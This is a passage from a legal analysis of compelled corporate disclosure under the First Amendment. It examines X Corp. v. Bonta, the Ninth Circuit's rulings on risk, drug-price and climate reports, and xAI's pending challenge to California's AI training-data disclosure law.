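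On the narrowest reading, the state would have to argue that silence about the date deceives customers. That is plausible for a developer that advertises its model as up to date, but not for one that makes no such claim. If that argument failed, the law would face the Central Hudson test, which it would also have a good chance of passing. The disclosure directly supplies the missing information, and the law requires nothing else. California lost in *NIFLA* partly because it could have publicized its own programmes, but no state can publish a date that only the developer knows.

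A facial challenge would therefore probably fail. Even if the law were invalid as applied to the university's free research model, that application would have to substantially outweigh the valid ones, and most of the models covered would be commercial products. The university could still challenge the law as applied to its own model. The analysis would change if the legislature also required developers to assess whether the age of the data made their models unsafe for medical use. Each developer would then have to publish a judgment about risk on which experts might well disagree, and the state could no longer count on courts to apply the Zauderer test or treat the disclosure as commercial speech.

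## X Corp. v. Bonta and compelled reports on content moderation

In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided on September 4, 2024, the Ninth Circuit held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech, misinformation and similar content. Judge Milan Smith wrote for a unanimous three-judge panel that these reports were not commercial speech, so the state had to satisfy strict scrutiny. The statute, AB 587, required companies to describe what they already did, as many AI disclosure laws do, but it didn't require them to remove anything.

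### What AB 587 required

California's AB 587, enacted in September 2022, applied to social media companies with gross revenue of at least $100 million a year. The law required them to post their terms of service publicly, including how users could flag content and what the company might do about it. They also had to send the Attorney General a report twice a year, and the Attorney General had to publish all the reports in a searchable online collection.

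Part of the report originally covered five categories of content: harassment, foreign interference in politics, hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, and misinformation or disinformation. The legislature later added a sixth, the distribution of controlled substances. A company had to state whether its terms defined each category, give any definition, and describe any policy that addressed it. It also had to report how many items it had flagged in these categories, how many it had acted on, how often users had viewed and shared them, and how many of its decisions it had reversed on appeal. It had to break these figures down, for example by whether an employee, a user or software had flagged the item. In *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, law professor Eric Goldman counted at least 161 separate disclosures even before the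 legislature added the sixth category.

A company didn't have to adopt any of the categories, and one with no definition of extremism could say so. But a company that materially omitted or misrepresented required information faced a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day. In setting the amount, the court had to consider whether the company had made a reasonable, good-faith attempt to comply.

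The table separates the parts of the law, because X challenged only some of them on appeal and the courts blocked fewer still.

| Part of AB 587 | Did X challenge it on appeal? | Status since the 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Posting the terms of service | No | In force |
| Reporting the current terms and any changes | Yes | In force |
| Reporting general moderation practices, such as when a human reviews an automated decision | Yes | In force |
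| Reporting definitions of the six categories and policies on them | Yes | Permanently blocked |
| Reporting statistics on content in the six categories | Yes | Permanently blocked |

### Why the trial court refused an injunction

X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, in September 2023. It argued that AB 587 violated its freedom of speech, the dormant commerce clause and section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from liability for removing objectionable material in good faith. Its request for a preliminary injunction relied only on the speech and section 230 arguments.

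Judge William Shubb of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California denied the request in *X Corp. v. Bonta* on December 28, 2023. He readily classified the terms of service that companies must post as commercial speech because they describe a product, companies usually publish them anyway, and people may use them to decide whether to join a platform. He upheld the duty to post them under the lenient Zauderer test.

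The reports to the Attorney General were a harder case because, as Shubb acknowledged, they were not advertisements and companies had no particular economic motive to write them. He applied the Zauderer test anyway, because the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits had recently used it for duties under Texas and Florida law that he considered strikingly similar. Under that test, he found the reports purely factual, since a company only had to identify its existing policies and supply objective data about its own actions. He also found them uncontroversial, relying on the Ninth Circuit's ruling in the Berkeley phone case.

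X objected that tracking so many figures would be very expensive. Shubb agreed that the compliance burden looked substantial, but held that the test concerns burdens on speech as well as costs, and that no company had to use the state's categories. He also rejected X's section 230 argument, because AB 587 penalized companies for failing to disclose their moderation decisions, not for the decisions themselves.

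### Why the Ninth Circuit allowed a facial challenge

X appealed the ruling on the reports and their penalties, but not the ruling on the duty to post terms of service. Its arguments focused on the six categories, and the panel decided only whether California could require the definitions, policies and statistics tied to those categories. Judge Smith called these requirements the "Content Category Report" provisions, shortened here to "category reports".

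The Supreme Court had decided *Moody v. NetChoice* two months earlier, and Smith remarked that nobody in the case had yet paid much attention to the requirements for a facial challenge. The panel still found that X Corp. had met them, because every covered company had to take a position on the same contentious subjects, even if it only reported that it had chosen not to define them. The court therefore did not need to examine each platform separately.

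### Why the category reports were not commercial speech

The reports did not propose a commercial transaction, as California appeared to concede, and Smith took such a proposal to be the usual mark of commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit had previously treated some other statements as commercial, including individual sales solicitations, contract negotiations and retail product warnings such as Berkeley's. Smith reasoned that these all communicate the terms of an actual or potential transaction. A category report also conveys whether the company believes certain kinds of content should be defined and prohibited.

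He then applied the Bolger factors and found at least two of the three missing. The reports were not advertisements, and companies had no economic motive for their content. California did not dispute Shubb's findings on either point. Goldman, who welcomed the result, thinks the finding on economic motive is vulnerable because any corporate disclosure can affect sales if customers use it to choose a service. A court that took this broader view could classify many more company reports as commercial.

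California's main reply was that AB 587 required companies to report only on policies they already had. Smith accepted that a platform's existing terms and moderation policies may be commercial speech, but held that its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them are a different kind of speech. His examples were whether a platform regards a post quoting campus protest rhetoric as hate speech, or a post about election fraud as misinformation. The company's answer would be a view on a political dispute, and writing it into a policy would not make it commercial.

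These examples go somewhat beyond the statute. AB 587 required companies to report definitions, existing policies and totals, but not to give reasons for a policy or judge any particular post. The opinion makes a better argument when it observes that companies had to recast their practices "in language prescribed by the State". A platform that bans threats and slurs but avoids the word "extremism" would have had to decide which of its rules concerned extremism, or tell the public that none did.

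The panel also refused to treat speech as commercial just because consumers might find it useful. If usefulness were enough, Smith wrote, a state could make a platform disclose its managers' political affiliations, since some users would want to know whether its content was politically skewed. States often defend disclosure laws by arguing that people need the information to choose a product. Under *X Corp. v. Bonta*, usefulness to customers can support a disclosure, but it does not determine which test applies.

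Smith also disagreed with Shubb about the Texas and Florida laws. Those laws required platforms to disclose their moderation standards, rule changes or general statistics, but not how they treated particular controversial categories. Smith acknowledged that the rulings on those laws might still be relevant to the less specific parts of California's report.

### Why the law failed strict scrutiny

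The panel applied strict scrutiny because it found that the reports were not commercial speech and California did not contest that the provisions were content-based. The state had argued for the Zauderer test and, as a fallback, the Central Hudson test. It did not argue that the law could survive strict scrutiny.

The panel did not decide whether California's interest in transparency was compelling. It held that the law was not narrowly tailored, because consumers could still be meaningfully informed by less intrusive disclosures, and suggested two:

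- A company could disclose whether it moderates certain categories of speech without having to define them in a public report.
- A company could publish a sample of the posts it had removed without having to explain why.

A footnote adds that the panel was not deciding whether either alternative would be constitutional. Goldman objects that a disclosure that might itself be unconstitutional is not really an alternative. The objection has some force, particularly against the first suggestion. Elsewhere in the opinion, Smith described "whether to moderate such expression" as one of the contentious questions on which the law forced companies to reveal an opinion, and the first suggestion would reveal the same thing. A legislature that redrafted its law this way would therefore still risk a challenge. The sample of removed posts is safer on this point because it would show what the company did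 without requiring it to characterize the posts.

### The settlement with California

The Ninth Circuit ordered Judge Shubb to suspend the category reports and to decide whether the rest of the law could operate without them. It did not rule on the duties to report the current terms of service and general moderation practices. It also did not decide X's section 230 argument or X's claims that AB 587 discriminated by viewpoint and interfered with editorial judgment.

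The parties settled before Shubb had to decide what else to block. They filed their agreement on February 24, 2025, according to Goldman's *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*. The court adopted it as a judgment on March 4, according to the California Legislature's analysis of *SB 251* (2025). The judgment declared that the category reports violated the First Amendment both facially and as applied to X, and permanently barred the Attorney General from enforcing them. California agreed to pay $345,576 of X's legal fees and costs. X gave up its challenge to the rest of AB 587, and the court dismissed its commerce clause and section 230 claims for good.

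Platforms must still post their terms of service, report changes to them twice a year and describe in general terms how they enforce them. Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel, who wrote AB 587, was disappointed but glad that important provisions had survived, according to the Washington Examiner's *California social media law that drew X ire is partially dismissed*. The Attorney General's office told Courthouse News that it was committed to enforcing the remaining requirements. Goldman doubts that the state is eager to enforce them, because a company facing a penalty could challenge the requirements as applied to it. Goldman also expects platforms to comply by making vague statements.

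California agreed to the judgment, so no court decided after a full trial whether the category reports were constitutional. The only appellate reasoning in the case is the Ninth Circuit's finding that X was likely to win, which remains precedent for federal trial courts in California and the other western states in the circuit.

### Do such reports inform users or put pressure on platforms?

X's critics and supporters disagreed more about AB 587's likely effects than about its literal requirements. In its opening brief, X called the law part of a "concerted effort" to limit or eliminate lawful speech that the state disliked (Communications Litigation Today, *Bonta Has Already Threatened X Under New AB-587 Law*, 2024). In its reply brief, X argued that the law was meant to use public pressure to reduce "awful but lawful" speech (Communications Litigation Today, *Calif. Social Media Transparency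 Law 'Fails Constitutional Muster,' Says X's Reply*, 2024). X added that the reports were unnecessary because it already published all its moderation policies.

Critics described two ways the law could pressure platforms to remove more content. Publication might provoke a public outcry against a platform that removed little of the listed content. Officials might also investigate a platform for misdescribing its moderation, and the platform could remove more to avoid this. X pointed to a November 2022 letter about election disinformation, in which the Attorney General mentioned AB 587 to five large social media companies.

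Press and free-speech groups compared platforms to publishers. In its case summary *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the free-speech organization FIRE likened moderation policies to newspapers' editorial decisions. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), argued that requiring publishers to disclose their editorial standards discourages them from publishing speech that the requirement makes riskier to carry, and prevents them from describing those standards in their own way. Goldman thinks this distortion of editorial choices is the law's real harm, and that the court should have relied on it instead of the definition of commercial speech.

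The law's defenders said it only gave users information. Assemblymember Jesse Gabriel's office called it "a pure transparency measure" that required no particular moderation policy, in *Author of AB 587 Issues Statement on Federal Court Decision* (2023). The state argued in the California Attorney General's *Answering Brief* (2024) that the reports would help people choose a platform and learn what could get them banned. It said the 2022 letter had mentioned AB 587 only once, in a footnote that accurately described the upcoming disclosure requirements. It also pointed out that only a court could impose a penalty, and that the Attorney General had neither investigated nor charged X under the law.

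The defenders are right that nothing in the text of AB 587 let officials order a platform to remove a post, and the single footnote is weak evidence of a threat. They explain less well why the state chose these categories. A user who wants to know what might lead to a ban needs all of the platform's rules, including those on nudity, spam and copyright, but the statute required detailed figures mainly on politically disputed speech. Those figures did include information missing from a platform's published rules, such as how often it reversed its own decisions.

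The panel accepted that companies would face criticism however they moderated the listed content, and it considered this effect in its analysis. But it refused to consider whether California's officials had intended the effect, because a bad legislative motive is not a basis for striking down a statute. Evidence that legislators wanted to pressure the industry therefore does not establish a violation by itself, and a company that relies on *X Corp. v. Bonta* needs to show what a disclosure law makes it say.

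### X's suit against New York

New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act also requires large social media companies to report how they define and moderate hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. X sued to block it in June 2025. The law's sponsors, Brad Hoylman-Sigal and Grace Lee, told Fortune (2025) that how far Elon Musk would go to avoid disclosing "straightforward information" showed why New York needed the law.

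X argued that the New York statute was materially identical to the provisions that had failed in California (MLex, *X Corp. defends legal challenge to New York content-moderation law*, 2025). Judge John Cronan, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, dismissed the suit on August 26, 2026. He found that the law required "purely factual and uncontroversial information" and was reasonably related to the state's interest in letting people make informed choices about social media (Stempel, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X*, Reuters, 2026). *Judge Dismisses Musk's X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (Insurance Journal, 2026) quotes Cronan as saying that companies had only "to speak truthfully about their offerings".

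Cronan thus treated the required disclosures as descriptions of a service, while Smith had treated them as political opinions. Cronan could disagree because Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind courts in New York. Any appeal would go to the Second Circuit, which already reads the Zauderer test broadly.

A related case may influence that court. New York's separate Hateful Conduct Law requires social media companies to have a policy on hateful conduct, and a federal trial judge had blocked it under strict scrutiny. The Second Circuit then asked New York's highest court how to interpret the law, indicating that it would probably be constitutional under one reading but not under another. The state court was divided but chose the reading that would probably save the law (Mann and Polster, 2026, *In 'Volokh v. James', a Narrow Reading Saves New York's Hateful Conduct*). Companies do not have to adopt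 the state's definition of hateful conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* (2026). AB 587 also let companies keep their own definitions, or have none, and the Ninth Circuit still blocked its category reports. If the Second Circuit decides that this freedom is enough to save a reporting law, its ruling will be in direct tension with the Ninth Circuit's.

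### The narrow and the broad holding

Read narrowly, *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerns compelled opinions on political controversies, and requires strict scrutiny when a state makes a social media company report whether and how it defines and moderates disputed categories of speech that the state has selected. Under this reading, states could still require reports on less contentious subjects, including a company's general practices. The opinion offers good support for this reading. Smith distinguished the Texas and Florida laws on this ground and declined to rule on the parts of California's report that mentioned no category. Defenders of disclosure laws prefer the narrow reading, and Judge Bernal distinguished the case when he refused to suspend California's training-data law.

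On a broad reading, a state must satisfy strict scrutiny whenever it makes a company write a report that conveys the company's own views or judgments and neither advertises a product nor communicates the terms of a transaction. Strict scrutiny would apply even if the state called the law a transparency measure or showed that customers would use the information. This reading relies on Smith's definition of commercial speech and on the example of the managers' politics. An AI developer could invoke it against a duty to publish a safety framework. The reading goes further than the panel needed to go to decide the case, but the opinion does not expressly limit its reasoning to social media.

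## Court rulings on risk, price and climate reports by companies

In three other cases, the Ninth Circuit has ruled on laws that require companies to report on the risks of their online services, the prices of their drugs, or their greenhouse gas emissions. These reports are more like AI safety disclosures than product labels are, because the company has to compile a document about its own business. California lost the first case in August 2024, Oregon won the second a year later, and California won part of the third on November 9, 2026. Under the broad reading of *X Corp. v. Bonta*, strict scrutiny can apply to company reports unrelated to content moderation, and the latest ruling partly supports that reading.

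### California's reports on risks to children

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act (2022) regulates online services that people under 18 are likely to use. Its central duty was to write a risk report, called a "Data Protection Impact Assessment". Before offering a new service, a business had to consider eight questions, such as whether the design could expose children to harmful or potentially harmful content, whether the algorithms could harm them, and whether any features prolonged their use of the service. The business then had to write a plan, with a timetable, to reduce or eliminate each risk before children gained access.

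These reports would have stayed confidential, even if the Attorney General asked for copies. A business that broke the act faced penalties of up to $2,500 per child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. However, a business in substantial compliance with the reporting duties would first get 90 days to correct a violation.

NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, sued in December 2022. Judge Beth Labson Freeman, a federal trial judge in northern California, blocked the whole act in September 2023. On appeal, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), a unanimous Ninth Circuit panel kept her order in place for the risk reports and some connected provisions, and set aside the rest of the order. Judge Milan Smith wrote the opinion, which the court issued 19 days before his opinion in *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

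California argued that the reports were incidental to its regulation of how companies handle children's data. Smith replied that the reporting duty mainly compelled speech, and that a state can't shield such a duty from challenge by putting it in the same statute as rules about conduct. The state also pointed out that the reports were confidential. Smith answered that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government receives the information, citing *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which California had demanded the names of charities' major donors.

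The state's last argument was that a company could estimate the risk of exposure to harmful material without saying what material is harmful. Smith countered with the state's own example of a student who researches eating disorders for a school project and is then shown more content on the subject. A company can't tell whether the extra content creates a risk until it decides which content about eating disorders harms children, and it can't reduce the risk until it decides what to block.

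This is why the panel held that the law compelled opinions. It found that the reports met none of the three Bolger factors for commercial speech, because they weren't advertisements, companies had no clear economic motive to write them, and they went beyond the company's own service to address controversial public issues, including harm from what other people post. The panel found a separate reason for strict scrutiny in the duty to mitigate, which it said "deputized" companies to censor lawful material that the state could not have banned directly.

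The panel assumed that protecting children was a compelling interest but found the law poorly tailored to it. California could have encouraged companies to offer voluntary content filters, taught parents and children to use them, or enforced existing criminal laws. It could also have required reports on data practices and product design without referring to harmful content. Keeping the reports confidential made the compelled speech less burdensome, which helped the state's case a little, but it also meant the reports would do little to inform the public.

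Smith left room for other risk reports. He wrote that a duty to measure and disclose certain types of risk "might not create a problem", but that here the risk was that children would see disfavoured speech. He contrasted the reports with a California privacy regulation that requires businesses handling the data of at least 10 million consumers a year to publish figures such as the number of requests to delete data. He declined to decide whether a report covering only addictive design features or the collection of sensitive data would be valid.

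Commentators disagree about how much the case has in common with *X Corp. v. Bonta*. *Transparently Unconstitutional* (2024), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, groups the two together as attempts by California to make platforms suppress protected speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold argue that they differ because the danger in the children's case was more that companies would have to judge other people's speech than that they would have to take a political position. This distinction makes it easier to limit the ruling to laws that make companies judge speech. A report on whether a product could catch fire involves prediction and judgment, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to decide what anyone may say or read.

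Judge Freeman then reconsidered the act's other provisions, including its limits on the use of children's data, because the panel had found that nobody had examined their full range of applications as *Moody v. NetChoice* requires. In March 2025 she blocked the whole act again, reasoning that its coverage depended on the content of a service and that it failed strict scrutiny. California appealed, but this later dispute mainly concerns the rest of the act, so the 2024 opinion is the relevant one for compelled risk reports.

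### Oregon's reports on drug prices

Oregon's HB 4005 (2018) requires drug manufacturers to explain large price increases. According to *Oregon Court Upholds Drug Price Transparency Law* (Anderson, 2025), they must report substantial increases for drugs that cost more than $100 a month, along with financial information about the drugs. A manufacturer must report its costs, the factors behind the increase, and whether a generic version exists, among other things. Manufacturers send the reports to the state's Department of Consumer and Business Services (Bloomberg Government, *Ninth Circuit Reverses PhRMA Win Against Oregon's Drug Law*, 2025). The department must post the information on its website, but it withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their disclosure.

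The industry's main lobbying group, Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), sued in 2019. In early 2024, Judge Michael Mosman of the federal trial court in Oregon ruled in its favour on two points, as Policy & Medicine reported. He held that requiring yearly reports on price increases violated the First Amendment, and that the public-interest exception for trade secrets took the manufacturers' property without compensation. On August 26, 2025, the Ninth Circuit reversed the judgment in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Judge Lucy Koh wrote the opinion, and Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part.

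The majority held that the price reports were commercial speech and that the law passed the Central Hudson test. According to FindLaw, the court found that Oregon had substantial interests in making drug pricing more transparent, holding manufacturers to account and helping purchasers negotiate. The majority needed little proof that the reports would help. Philomath News quotes it as saying that it was "common sense" that collecting and publishing information about drug prices would advance the state's goal. Healthcare Innovation's *Oregon Drug Pricing Transparency Law Remains In Effect* (2025) reports that the majority also reasoned that buyers know much less than manufacturers about the market, and that the dissent concerned the First Amendment.

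A price is a term of sale, so a report on prices fits the definition of commercial speech in *X Corp. v. Bonta* better than a report on hate speech does. The explanation of a price increase is harder to classify. Oregon did not require manufacturers to say whether their prices were fair or to endorse any policy on them, although drug prices are a political issue and PhRMA's spokesman said after the ruling that the state was forcing companies to speak on "a controversial topic". *What you don't know can hurt you*, a legal newsletter's commentary on the case, concludes that in the Ninth Circuit a reporting requirement now faces strict scrutiny only if it compels a political or ideological statement.

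PhRMA also lost its claim about trade secrets. It had argued that the public-interest exception was invalid on its face because every disclosure under it would be a taking. The Ninth Circuit rejected that claim under the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which considers the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, the economic impact of the rule, and the character of the government's action.

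After the takings ruling, a manufacturer could still argue that the publication of one valuable secret was a taking, with evidence of what it had expected and what it lost. The Ninth Circuit did not hold that states may publish trade secrets freely. In its petition to the Supreme Court, PhRMA (2026) argues that the Ninth Circuit "nullified" the Takings Clause for highly regulated industries and departed from the rulings of other appeals courts. PhRMA also asks the Court to review the First Amendment ruling. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists the petition as pending in its entry *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*.

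### California's reports on emissions and climate risk

Governor Newsom signed two climate disclosure laws in October 2023. SB 253 applies to companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. They must report their greenhouse gas emissions every year, in three categories known as scopes, as defined in Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026):

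- Scope 1 consists of emissions from sources that the company owns or controls, such as its factories and vehicles.
- Scope 2 consists of emissions from the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that it buys.
- Scope 3 consists of other indirect emissions, such as those of its suppliers and of customers who use its products.

The first reports on Scopes 1 and 2 were due on November 10, 2026, and Scope 3 reporting was to begin in 2027. The reports go to the state's air regulator, the California Air Resources Board, and are meant for the public.

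SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change and the measures they have adopted in response. It doesn't require them to adopt any measures. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represents the challengers, says a company could face penalties of up to $50,000 a year, even if it had never spoken publicly about the climate. The Ninth Circuit estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

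The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups sued in 2024. They argued that the laws violated the First Amendment, were preempted by the federal Clean Air Act and unduly burdened interstate commerce. The appeal focused on the First Amendment claim. On August 13, 2025, Judge Otis Wright of the federal trial court in Los Angeles refused to block either law, finding that both regulated commercial speech. He considered the emissions reports factual and quantitative and reviewed them under the lenient Zauderer test, according to FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate-Risk Reporting*.

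The challengers asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend the laws during the appeal. They argued that the reports were unrelated to any product, service or transaction, and that California wanted to "embarrass" companies into following its climate policies (Morrison Foerster, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261*, 2025). On November 18, 2025, the court suspended SB 261 but not SB 253, in a two-sentence order that gave no reasons (Foley & Lardner, *Ninth Circuit Stays Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261*). At the January 2026 hearing, the judges focused on the difference between standardized data and narrative that depends on judgment (FBT Gibbons, *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*).

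The panel made much the same distinction when it decided the appeal, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, on November 9, 2026. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote for the majority. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that all the judges found SB 261 likely invalid, but that Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked both laws in full. The ruling concerns only a preliminary injunction.

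Companies must still report their Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions. Nguyen classified these reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's operations that matter to its investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the opinion as comparing them to "product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may signal a risk of lower returns. Companies did not have to accept blame for their emissions or endorse the state's climate policy.

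The majority applied the Central Hudson test to these reports and did not decide whether the Zauderer test was available. California had substantial interests in giving investors information that companies already had and in reducing emissions. Studies in the record found that mandatory Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting had reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%. The challengers proposed that the state cover only publicly traded companies or make its own estimates, but the majority did not think the law had to be that narrow.

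California also claimed an interest in preventing misleading speech, arguing that some companies advertised their environmental commitments deceptively, but it failed to establish that interest. The court found no evidence that companies routinely misled people when they talked about climate change, and did not consider it inherently misleading for a company with environmentally friendly branding to lobby against climate laws.

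The Scope 3 requirement failed even though it also requires companies to report figures. The majority held that these reports were not commercial speech because emissions by suppliers and customers were too remote from a company's own operations and investors' decisions. Under strict scrutiny, it found the requirement poorly tailored because a company would have to collect data from others or use industry averages, and neither method was accurate enough to justify compelling the reports. California had also submitted no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions, and voluntary reports or estimates by the state would be less burdensome.

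SB 261 failed because its reports required companies to predict uncertain events, such as new legislation, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to decide how climate change ought to influence their business strategies. The court saw the resulting statements as subjective and value-laden, made on a politically contested subject within a framework the state prescribed. It also held that California could instead encourage voluntary disclosure and reduce emissions by regulating them directly.

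Under strict scrutiny, a direct rule about a company's conduct can count as less restrictive than a disclosure law, because it doesn't compel anyone to speak. Legislators often choose disclosure because it seems milder than telling a company how to run its business.

The trial court must now decide whether SB 253 can operate without Scope 3. If it can't, California could lose the Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports as well. Daryl Joseffer, who leads the Chamber's litigation arm, called the ruling an "important victory" and said the Chamber would seek permanent injunctions.

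### Which features predict the outcome

The three cases produced five separate outcomes, because the Ninth Circuit treated each type of climate report differently. The table compares them.

| Report | Fact or judgment | Who receives it | Link to a sale or investment | Duty to mitigate | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to children | Judgment | Attorney General, on request | None | Yes | Strict scrutiny | Blocked |
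| Drug prices | Mostly fact | State department, which publishes most of it | Direct | No | Central Hudson | Upheld |
| Own emissions and purchased energy (Scopes 1 and 2) | Fact | State regulator and the public | Indirect, through investors | No | Central Hudson | In force |
| Emissions of suppliers and customers (Scope 3) | Estimated fact | State regulator and the public | Too remote | No | Strict scrutiny | Likely invalid |
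| Climate-related financial risk (SB 261) | Judgment | The public | Too weak, in the court's view | No | Strict scrutiny | Likely invalid |

Both reporting requirements that the court treated as commercial speech survived, and the three that it treated as non-commercial failed. A state defending a reporting law in the Ninth Circuit therefore has to persuade the court that the required reports are commercial speech, even if it can't persuade the court to apply the Zauderer test.

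Whether a law requires facts or judgments predicts four of the five results. The exception, Scope 3, suggests that the facts should also concern the company's own conduct. The risk reports on children failed this second condition in part, since they covered harm from material that users post. A law that requires records of what a company has done is therefore easier to defend than one that requires its view of what others might do.

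Who receives the report makes little difference. The requirement for confidential reports on children failed in court, and Oregon's requirement for published price reports survived. Confidentiality may reduce the burden on a company, but it weakens any claim that the law informs consumers or investors, which is the usual argument for treating the speech as commercial. A state that collects confidential reports would have to justify the law more by how its officials use them.

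A duty to mitigate risk seems to make a law harder to defend, but it is hard to tell by how much because only the Design Code had one. The duty mattered there because companies would have reduced the risk by removing lawful speech. A duty to repair a physical defect would not raise that objection. A law without a duty to mitigate can also fail, as SB 261 did even though it only required companies to describe their measures.

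Sokhansanj and Arnold suggested in June 2026, before the climate ruling, that judges might be more suspicious of disclosures that make a product look harmful than of those that explain how it works. The ruling fits this suggestion poorly, because the emissions reports survived even though they can make a company look bad and the majority compared them to warnings. The ruling is more consistent with the article's advice that legislators ask for facts instead of judgments.

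Five results from one appeals court are a small sample, and courts elsewhere may disagree, as the judge who dismissed X's New York suit did.

### Where the rulings conflict

The rulings are hardest to reconcile on what makes a report commercial. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit refused to treat speech as commercial merely because consumers would find it useful. In the climate case, the majority relied heavily on the usefulness of emissions data to investors, although neither an emissions report nor a moderation report proposes a sale. Whether speech is factual is supposed to be a separate question from whether it is commercial, so the rulings can't easily be reconciled by arguing that emissions are facts while moderation categories involve opinions. Bennett, who had joined the opinion on the Design Code, would have blocked even the Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports.

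If a link to investment makes speech commercial, the financial-risk reports required by SB 261 should have had a good claim to be commercial speech, because they concern the risk of losing money. Federal securities rules have long required public companies to describe the main risks to their business, which also requires prediction. The court gave more weight to the political controversy over climate change and to the reports' judgments about strategy. Those features distinguish SB 261 from most securities disclosures, but the ruling leaves unclear how much controversy makes a statement about financial risk non-commercial speech.

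Oregon's law requires a company to give its reasons, and *X Corp. v. Bonta* did not treat a company's reasons as commercial speech. Georgetown Law describes laws like Oregon's as requiring manufacturers to "justify" price increases, yet the Ninth Circuit held that the price reports were commercial speech. The best way to reconcile the two rulings is that a manufacturer can explain an increase by pointing to costs and market conditions, without taking a political position. That distinction becomes less convincing as a state asks a company to do more to defend its decision.

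The court's statements about risk assessments are also mixed. In 2024, Smith suggested that a state might validly require a company to measure and disclose risks unrelated to speech. In 2026, the court objected to the predictive judgments required by SB 261, which did not concern harmful content. This supports the broad reading of *X Corp. v. Bonta*, because strict scrutiny now covers some risk reports by companies of every kind. But Smith's remark was not needed to decide his case and does not bind later panels, and in 2026 the court combined several objections and did not say that requiring predictions would be enough on its own to invalidate a law. A state could still defend a law requiring a company to make a technical forecast about its own product, if the forecast did not depend on a political dispute or on a view of what the company ought to do.

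The courts have also relied on different amounts of evidence. In the Oregon case, the court relied on common sense to find that price reports would help, while in the climate case the majority credited studies of the effect on emissions. Both laws passed the same test, so a state can't be sure in advance how much evidence it will need.

A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit generally can't overrule an earlier one, so later panels have to reconcile or distinguish these opinions. A larger panel could resolve the conflicts, and the parties to the climate case had until about November 23, 2026 to ask for one, according to WilmerHale. The Supreme Court could also resolve them, in the climate case or in PhRMA's.

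## The xAI challenge to California's training-data disclosure law

The Ninth Circuit must now decide how its rulings on company reports apply to an AI developer. In *X.AI LLC v. Bonta* (No. 26-1591), xAI asks the court to suspend AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI argues that the law compels its speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is unconstitutionally vague. In March 2026, a trial judge refused to suspend the law, and the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18. The court had published no decision as of November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

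### The history of the case

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On January 16, 2026 it asked for a preliminary injunction. California filed its opposition on February 2 and xAI replied on February 9, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Judge Jesus Bernal of the Central District of California heard the motion on February 23 and denied it on March 4.

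AB 2013 has no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that an Assembly committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and that the state's Department of Justice requested money from that law's fund to do so. Just before the ruling, xAI complained that California had not properly answered a court order about its enforcement plans (Weld, 2026, *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law*). Bernal still held that xAI had standing to sue, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law.

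xAI appealed on March 17. It described the ruling as "flawed from top to bottom" in its opening brief in May, according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California answered on July 15, its supporters filed briefs a week later, and xAI replied on September 4. Bernal has paused the case in his own court until the appeal is over, so the two sides are not yet producing the evidence he found missing. AB 2013 remains in force.

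xAI brought its speech and takings claims only as applied to itself, which spares it the comparison that *Moody v. NetChoice* requires in facial challenges. A win on either claim would directly protect only xAI, but the reasoning would bind trial courts across the Ninth Circuit if the court published it as precedent.

### Why Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech

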